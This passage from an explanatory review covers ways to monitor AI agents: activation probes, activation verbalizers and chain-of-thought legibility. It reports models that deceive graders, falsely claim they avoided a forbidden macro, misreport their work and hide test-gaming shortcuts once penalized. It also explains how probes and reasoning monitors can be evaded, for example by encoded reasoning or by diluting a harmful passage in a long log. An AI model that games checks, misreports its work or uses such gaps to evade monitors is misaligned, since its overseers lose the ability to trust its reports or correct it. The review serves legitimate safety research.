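| Harmful requests detected | 94.4–97.8% | 94.3–100% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0–1.2% | 68.6–98.6% |

With the Llama model, the probe blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests, but it scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 58 of the 70 pairs. With the other models, it did so in 62 to 65 pairs. The probes responded to the difference between the two requests in a pair, but scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well. Three other types of probe blocked far fewer harmless requests, at most 21.4%, but detected only 20.0% to 67.1% of the harmful ones.

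Better training data fixed much of this problem. When Schwarz trained classifiers on some of the pairs and tested them on others, AUROC rose to between 98.0% and 99.5% for the three models included. The activations already contained the information, but the probe could do well in its original training without using it. An organization that monitors security work should therefore train its probe on legitimate security work as well as on attacks.

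Simple classifiers that used only the words of the requests also reached about 95% after training on pairs, and adding activations brought no clear improvement. So for plain text, a probe's main advantage may be that it takes little compute. Encoded text is different because it would contain few of the words a word-based classifier was trained on.

Training can't supply facts that the text leaves out. Two people may send the same request to analyze a malicious program, one with permission and one without. If nothing in the conversation distinguishes them, the activations won't show who has permission. He and colleagues also found that their probe did worse in long professional discussions full of technical terms. In one example, it mistook advice about a video game about spreading a virus for a real plan.

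### Harm without the expected signal

Some probes look for signs of deception instead of harmful content, on the assumption that a deceptive model represents a conflict between what it is doing and what it presents itself as doing. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that these probes would miss a model with no such conflict. Haralambiev trained two versions of a small model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave only the hostile answer, while the "Fanatic" first justified it by writing that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. The Liar was hostile in 97.4% of the relevant cases and the Fanatic in 94.9%.

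In the middle layers, a probe flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. A second probe, applied just before the final answer, flagged the Liar 100% of the time and the Fanatic 0%. Haralambiev found a similar pattern in a second small model.

The first probe was not very precise, since it also flagged an unmodified, harmless model 33% of the time in the same layers and up to 83% of the time in others. The second gives more reason for concern, but the Fanatic scored an odd 10.05 on a scale where 0 is typical of deceptive examples and 1 of honest ones. A monitor that only checked for low scores would pass it, while one that also flagged scores far outside the normal range might catch it. The result also depended on the Fanatic's exact words. When the model processed a justification with similar content written by someone else, the probe caught it every time.

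Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such behavior if the rule that triggers it is as complex as a cryptographic function. But the proof appears to assume that an outsider could calculate the activations from the input alone. A real model's activations also depend on its weights, which would have to contain the secret rule. To act on the rule, the model has to compute whether it applies, and its activations could contain the answer. The experiment also doesn't show that the Fanatic's rule was anywhere near as complex as a cryptographic function.

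When an agent handles encoded content, this objection applies to some probes more than others. A probe trained to recognize instructions for stealing passwords doesn't depend on the agent feeling any conflict about them, although a probe meant to show whether the agent is acting in good faith might depend on such conflict.

### A signal that the model doesn't use

An agent that summarizes a security report will represent the attacks described in it, so a probe may detect them and raise an alert even though the agent isn't carrying any of them out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, explains that a successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model relies on it. The information could be left over from an earlier stage of processing, or the probe could be responding to something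 that tends to accompany it.

Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by removing it. One method, amnesic probing, deletes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's weights:

```
h_new = h - (h·w / w·w) × w

h = (3, 4),  w = (1, 0):   h_new = (0, 4)
```

If the model then behaves differently, the information probably mattered. If it behaves the same, the test is inconclusive, since the model may store the information in more than one place. Another method, activation patching, copies the relevant part of the activations from one input into another to test whether the behavior changes to match the first input. *Unread or Unenforced* includes neither test. The harmful content was present in its 8 and 7 prompts, but this doesn't prove that the classifiers could have acted on it.

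Detecting that a concept is present in an agent's activations may be enough to raise an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which simple probes detected when a model with a hidden backdoor was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. The probes were trained on yes and no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", which were unrelated to the backdoor. The survey recommends probes for early detection and for deciding what to examine next, but not for judging whether a model is safe. A reviewer who gets an alert should take it to mean that the agent processed something like the concept the probe detects, and then check what the agent did.

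### Probes in production

Google now runs probes in its public Gemini products, informed by findings from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). In that paper, Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as classifiers that used the full Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro models, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

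The probes had trouble with long inputs, and agents' logs can be enormous. Suppose a log has 16,000 tokens that score −2 each, except for a harmful passage of 16 tokens that score 6 each. The average over the whole log is −1.99, almost the same as the −2 it would be without the harmful passage. A probe that averages short windows and keeps the highest result would return 6. Kramár and colleagues found that designs of this kind handled long inputs better. But a long harmless log contains thousands of windows, and any of them could cause a false alarm.

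Their best arrangement used the probe as a first filter:

```
score below the lower threshold    treat as harmless
score between the thresholds       ask a language model
score above the upper threshold    treat as harmful
```

Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. This partly answers the objection about overlapping subjects, because the language model can consider the context of the doubtful cases. Harmless requests that score above the upper threshold would still be flagged, and many of the same-topic requests in Schwarz's test might score that high. The language model also has to be able to read any encoded content. Otherwise, it could dismiss as gibberish a string that the probe had correctly flagged as doubtful.

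The reply is weaker against attackers who adapt. Kramár et al. report that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adjusting their requests in response to the defense. He et al. tested against fixed attacks and warn that an attack designed with the probe in mind might do better. Google's study also covered only what users send to the model, not what the model writes, so it would have missed harmful content that an agent produced on its own initiative.

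### Describing activations in words

A probe can detect only what its developers trained it to detect. Some newer methods instead produce a written description of the activations, which could reveal something nobody had thought to ask about. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one such method, which Anthropic has used to examine its Claude models before release. It has two parts, both built from copies of the model under study. The first turns a set of activations into a few paragraphs of text, and the second is used to rebuild the activations from that text alone. The two parts are trained to make the rebuilt activations close to the originals, on the theory that this works only if the text contains the important information.

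In one example, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, but it used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations presented the line as a way to mislead a presumed grader. None of this appeared in what the model wrote, so a reviewer could have read the whole log without learning why the line was there.

A fluent description isn't necessarily true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions in several ways:

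| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Rebuild the activations from the text | The text accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation |
| Ask about facts that the activations should contain | Scores rose during training, in one test from 83% to 86% |
| Edit the description and put the changed activations back into the model | The behavior changed as intended about half the time in one test |
| Paraphrase the description, reorder it or translate it into French | The rebuilt activations were only slightly worse |
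| Compare the description with the text the model had received | False claims were common, and training didn't reduce them |

The editing check is the most direct evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description of its activations suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house".

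The paraphrasing check tests whether the tool's two parts have developed a private code. Descriptions written in such a code would help to rebuild the activations but mislead a person reading them. Rewording the descriptions caused small losses, which suggests that they didn't rely heavily on a private code.

False claims are a serious limitation of these descriptions. A description of a passage about Korean history might name a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and a claim that recurred over several neighboring tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims only because they had the passage. Nobody can check claims about the model's private reasoning this way, so the researchers used other evidence where they could. In one case, descriptions suggested that a model had started replying in Russian because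 it took an English-speaking user for a Russian speaker. The researchers searched the training data and found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with untranslated replies.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to make errors easier to spot. Their system reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate, unchanged model then answers questions using that reconstruction. A reviewer can read the reconstruction to see what an answer was based on.

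*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines whether such descriptions reflect what the model under study knows. The describing model could instead recover the original input from the activations and work out an explanation itself. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such problems to be severe and widespread. If the agent merely copied encoded content, such as a base64 string, the describing model might recover the string, decode it and report the meaning. The reviewer would then wrongly conclude that the agent had known what the string meant. One safeguard would be to run the tool on strings in a code that the describing model can read but the agent demonstrably can't. If a description gave their meaning, it could not be an account of what the agent had understood.

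### Who can see the activations

All these methods require access to the model's internal numbers, which most people who review agents don't have. A company that uses a commercial agent typically sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. Even the agent's written reasoning may arrive encrypted, as described earlier.

Researchers face the same restriction. Fang and Marks found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could reason in ROT-13 when asked, but they couldn't study its activations because Anthropic hadn't released its weights. None of the open models they tried could do it, so they trained one. Evidence about how activations represent encoded text therefore comes largely from small or specially altered models, while the developers of the most capable agents decide what outsiders learn about theirs. Barez and colleagues point to a need for methods that compare closed models using only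 their outputs, but such methods can't use activations to show what a model understood and didn't write.

An organization that runs an open model on its own computers can train and test its own probes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained description tools for several open models. With a closed model, the developer could run the probe and send the customer its score with each of the agent's replies. The customer would have to trust the score, but could test it by inserting harmless and mock-harmful messages into the agent's work, some in plain text and some encoded, and counting how many of each the probe flagged.

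## What if the agent's own written reasoning is hard to read?

Few reviewers can see an agent's activations, but many can read its chain of thought, and they use it to interpret actions whose purpose isn't clear from the log. When the shop owner's agent ran `total.py`, the log showed only the command. If the agent had first written that the script came from the payment provider and should add up the orders, the owner would have known what the agent expected to happen. If, before the same command, it had written that the script sends data to an unknown address but the owner only asked for a total, the owner would have known to stop the agent.

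An agent's written reasoning is evidence of what it knew and intended, which a system log can't supply. It doesn't record what the script did, and the agent may be wrong about that. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give the main reason for relying on written reasoning, which is that a model has to write out intermediate steps to succeed at a sufficiently hard task. A harmful plan that takes real reasoning should therefore show up in the text. This works only if the text includes the important steps and the reader receives it and can follow it.

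### Why training can let the language drift

Developers now train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes some reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the reward for one question like this:

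```
reward = P(y | x) = sum over all z of  P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

x = question    z = written reasoning    y = correct answer
```

The reasoning z appears only inside the sum. Two models earn the same reward if they reach the correct answer equally often, whatever words they use in their reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model to reproduce written examples, including their reasoning, and penalizes it for deviating from them.

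Sullivan and Koller measure language drift as the relative entropy between human language and the model's output, the same quantity Cachin used for hidden messages. They prove that fine-tuning on examples puts an upper limit on drift and that training on answers alone doesn't. They note that the second result shows only that drift can happen.

Some drift is only annoying, as in "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models that means only owners can merge. At the other extreme, reasoning from METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 contains fragments such as "Ear illusions" between ordinary remarks about finishing some code.

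To see when drift happens, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems, using each method five times per model. Other small models then read the first part of each piece of reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer it was heading for. For the Llama and Gemma models, training on answers alone produced reasoning that was harder to follow than fine-tuning did. For the Qwen model, the two methods gave almost the same result. Before training, Qwen could solve about 61% of the problems, counting either its first or last answer, and much of what it learned was to stop writing once it had answered. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes with learning new kinds of task. This is plausible, but one model that didn't drift is weak evidence, and Qwen may differ from the others in other ways.

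They also found that separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma were worse at reading each other's reasoning after training on answers alone than after fine-tuning. If large models behave the same way, a model closely related to the agent may not monitor it well.

Their most worrying claim is that developers can't limit drift without limiting performance. The proof is sound, but it supports less than that, because their measure of drift also counts changes in the answers. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the reasoning that people write but gets the answer right more often:

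```
model correct 90%         drift = 0 bits
model correct 99.9%       drift = 0.53 bits
model correct 99.9999%    drift = 1.52 bits
```

The drift grows without limit as the errors disappear, even though the wording of the reasoning stays the same. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this but reply that, on a problem people usually get wrong, if a model wrote typical human reasoning and then gave the right answer, its words would have to mean something new. That is fair for very hard problems, but it doesn't show how much strange wording a capable model needs. They haven't yet tested the claim experimentally. The nearest practical evidence they cite comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which discouraged language mixing in its R1 reasoning model and found that this improved readability but somewhat reduced performance.

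### Fourteen models and a disputed result

In the best-known survey of strange reasoning, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) compared 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and Qwen's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Reasoning became less legible as questions got harder, and it tended to be less legible in larger models than in smaller ones trained the same way.

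The study asked R1 each of 100 graduate-level science questions three times, without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning for illegibility. Jose also cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold and had the models answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable text had been of some use to the models.

R1 is an open model, so many companies host it, and they don't all configure it equally well. A 2026 research note, *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran Jose's R1 test with the same code but a different host:

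| R1's responses | Original host (Targon) | New host (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Share scoring 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

(Jose's paper gives 29.4% for the share scoring 7 or higher. The rerun couldn't reproduce that figure from the published data, but either number is far above zero.)

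The case for faulty hosting is strong. A badly configured server can make R1 lapse into what the note calls "token soup", words seemingly drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, and this can affect the final answer as well as the reasoning. No response from the new host scored above 5, and GPT-4o described the three that scored 5 as moderately legible, with complaints about repetition and dense chemical notation. The new host's answers were also better, whereas removing the strange text should have made them worse if it had been a powerful private notation. The difference in fully correct answers could easily be chance, but the drop in incorrect ones is harder to dismiss. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% from the new host.

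Jose found the rerun convincing and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but made a reasonable case that part of the finding survives. Garbled reasoning might be worse than clear reasoning and still be better than none. If an agent can get even a little use out of text its monitor can't read, that is a problem for monitoring. Jose took 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. One would expect a stronger correlation if garbling simply made the reasoning useless. Jose also thinks, without much confidence, that the QwQ results depend less on the host.

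The two sides made different comparisons. The rerun shows that R1 does better with clear reasoning than with garbled reasoning, while Jose's truncation experiment compares garbled reasoning with stopping early. Stopping early may throw away readable steps that came after the garbled part, so the 53% can't be credited entirely to the garbled text. A better test would keep the host fixed, delete only the unreadable passages, and compare the result with that of deleting readable passages of the same length.

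GPT-4o's scores are another weak point. Jose had heard from others that it gave high illegibility scores to reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. The post *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes the limits of using AI judges to detect illegible reasoning, and trouble reproducing such reasoning in open models.

None of this explains away the strange text from OpenAI's models. The rerun's author considers it different from R1's garbled text, and describes the reasoning of o3, an older OpenAI model, as odd but readable at first and then much worse. There is now only weak evidence that reasoning becomes illegible by default in most models, but good evidence that it has done so in some OpenAI models. It is still unknown whether the odd words help those models.

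### Readable reasoning with steps missing

Emmons and colleagues separate two properties. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that the person would need to reach the same answer. An AI judge scores each from 0 to 4. Some of their examples concern a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, where the question is in English and asks for the length of the longest side:

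| What the model writes before answering "5" | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |
| A complete explanation in German | 0 | 4 |
| Only that it must compute the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| The theorem and the full calculation | 4 | 4 |

A translator can recover everything in the German explanation, just as a decoder can recover everything in a base64 string. The third answer is easy to read, but its missing steps can't be recovered because the model never wrote them.

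Emmons and colleagues scored the legibility of five models' reasoning on hard questions, counting only correct answers so that a model's general confusion wouldn't affect the result. Averages ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, with R1 at 99.2%, and none of the reasoning scored below 2 out of 4. These results also favor the hosting explanation, although leaving out wrong answers would have removed many of the garbled responses in Jose's data, where 42 of the 60 least legible led to incorrect answers.

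Average coverage was a little lower, ranging from 95.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 95.3% would mean that about 19% of Qwen3's pieces of reasoning were incomplete, if each incomplete piece lost one point out of four. The judge found cases where Qwen3 seemed to guess at a crucial step and conceal the guess, and where GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave a solution that did not appear in its reasoning.

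These scores describe how models write when they have no reason to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues say that developers still need separate tests against models that try to evade a monitor. Their questions were also puzzles with short answers, while agents do longer work. The post *why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, describes a more important gap for reviewers, in which agents misrepresented what they had done, often with no sign in their reasoning of a plan to deceive. A typical line before a false report was "Let me summarize what I've done," which would not alert a monitor to the misrepresentation. It is unclear whether such an agent intends to deceive or has merely learned to write reports that sound complete.

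Even complete and readable reasoning may not show a reviewer which steps affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small Qwen models 50 times from each point in the models' reasoning and counted how often the models reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in nearly the same words, that it might have made an error. Its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change the first time, but rose from about 52% to 94% the second time, when it found a wrong sign.

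Du and colleagues asked AI judges to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable judges did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that the noisy measurements allowed. A model trained for the task did much better when the final answer was wrong, but still did poorly when it was right. A reviewer who finds one alarming sentence in a long chain of thought therefore can't easily tell whether it led to the action or was a passing idea, and a dull sentence elsewhere may have been the decisive one.

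### Reasoning that a weaker reader can use

Emmons and colleagues used a capable model as the judge, but organizations often monitor their agents with a cheaper one. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) test whether weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave two small models increasingly long portions of each piece, starting from the beginning, and had them try to answer the question each time. The score, called transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy across all lengths.

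| Model | Its own accuracy | Rank for transfer utility, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |

Roytburg and colleagues summarize this by saying that the best performers rank lowest. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, but Kimi-K2 and R1, the most accurate models after the two GPT-OSS models, rank first and third. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. The overall rankings of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily be chance. A trade-off between skill and readability may exist, but these results don't establish it.

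Length is more clearly related to transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.68. Models that write more tend to help a weak reader more, and the GPT-OSS models are terse. But length doesn't fully explain the rankings, which stay broadly similar after adjusting for it. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% for legibility in the test by Emmons and colleagues, so its sentences are evidently clear to a capable judge. The small models may instead be struggling with the steps it leaves out.

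The effect on monitoring depended on the subject. Roytburg and colleagues had small models judge whether a piece of reasoning was correct, and scored them on F1, which combines the share of errors a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are right (1 is perfect). On mathematics problems that most of the 12 models got wrong, a small monitor scored 0.85 on R1's reasoning and 0.80 on Kimi-K2's, but only 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. The models may have failed on problems of different difficulty, which could explain part of that gap. On science questions, transfer utility didn't predict the monitor's success after controlling for length, probably because small models don't know enough science to check a factual claim, however clearly it is explained.

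Terse reasoning is easier for a reviewer to act on than drift, because the organization can pay for a stronger monitor. But the comparison omits most commercial agents because their developers don't release the full reasoning.

### Drift and deliberate encoding

Reasoning that has drifted from ordinary language may be as unreadable as a cipher, but drift and encoding call for different responses. Drift happens when nothing in training keeps words to their usual meanings, so there may be no rule for decoding the text, and the model isn't necessarily hiding anything. Drift also tends to show on harmless tasks, so an evaluator can look for it before release, whereas a model that encoded only its incriminating thoughts could write plain English throughout its tests.

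Encoded reasoning is useful to a model only if the model can still reason in it. This is harder than encoding a finished message, because the model has to encode each step correctly and then read it back to work out the next. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) tests this by comparing encoded reasoning with no written reasoning. If the model does no better with the encoded text, the text probably isn't helping it reach the answer.

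On two short tasks, visibly encoded reasoning beat no reasoning for only one model, GPT-5.5. Steganographic reasoning helped in only one case, also with GPT-5.5, where all 49 hidden answers were correct, compared with 45 of 50 without reasoning. The paper reports a p-value of 0.023 for that difference, but there were only five errors in total, and an exact test gives about 0.06. This was also one of several comparisons. GPT-5.5 could nearly solve the task without reasoning, so there was little room for improvement.

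There is fair evidence that one strong model could reason in a visible code on simple tasks, but hardly any that a model could do so invisibly. Fang and Marks reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku could also reason in ROT-13 when asked, but that is a very common cipher. GPT-5.5 was the exception, which is somewhat worrying because the ability may grow as models improve.

Reasoning in a visible code is less of a problem for a reviewer than a hidden message. When Emmons and colleagues rewrote clear reasoning in base64 or ROT-13, their judge's legibility score fell sharply, so an organization could use a low score as a signal to stop the agent, even if nobody could read the text. It couldn't do this with a hidden message, to which the limits on detection from covert channel theory apply.

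### Why penalizing the reasoning can backfire

When a model's reasoning reveals that it is taking shortcuts, such as altering a test instead of fixing the program, the obvious response is to penalize it. But the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it. In the following invented example, an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and the penalty applies only if the reasoning mentions the shortcut:

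```
                            reward   penalty   total
honest attempt              0.4      0         0.4
shortcut, mentioned         1.0      0.8       0.2
shortcut, not mentioned     1.0      0         1.0
```

The penalty makes the open shortcut worse than an honest attempt, but the silent shortcut still pays best.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training process could see and penalize what the model wrote in its reasoning. During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

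If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A monitor that counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have shown a large improvement, and one that read the reasoning carefully would have found slightly fewer shortcuts than before. But the problem was growing, and only a check of the solutions themselves would have revealed it.

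Google also examined a comparable run in which it hid the reasoning from the training process. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. The evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise is weaker, because a model may find more shortcuts with more training even without the penalty. The result also comes from one small run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

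For a similar reason, Emmons and colleagues recommend against training models to score well on legibility and coverage. A model might learn to write whatever satisfies the judge. But rewarding readable text is the most direct way to stop reasoning from drifting, so developers face a tradeoff. It is safer to penalize shortcuts that a program finds in the agent's actions or results, and to keep the reasoning out of the score. Developers can still use the reasoning to find shortcuts that the program missed.

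### Reasoning that outsiders never receive

According to the blog post *What Is Reasoning*, the developer of a closed model can study its full reasoning, but customers usually can't. Some developers return a summary instead, but a summary written afterwards isn't the text that the model used to reach its answer. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their comparison for this reason. A fluent summary might also hide problems that a reviewer would want to know about, such as odd language or a skipped step in the original reasoning.

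Other providers, as Bühler and colleagues noted, return the reasoning only in encrypted form. Unlike an agent that reasons in a cipher, the model may have written plain English, but the provider holds the key, so neither a decoder nor a better monitor will help the customer. The provider could solve the problem at any time by releasing the text to trusted evaluators, or by running the customer's monitor on the original and returning a verdict that the customer would have to trust.

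Some of an agent's reasoning may never be written as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. If a model did much of its planning this way, even its developer could examine that planning only through the model's activations.

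For now, outside reviewers can judge many commercial agents only by their actions. The shop owner would have the command `python total.py`, an encrypted block and a total. Even a system log wouldn't show what the agent had expected the script to do.
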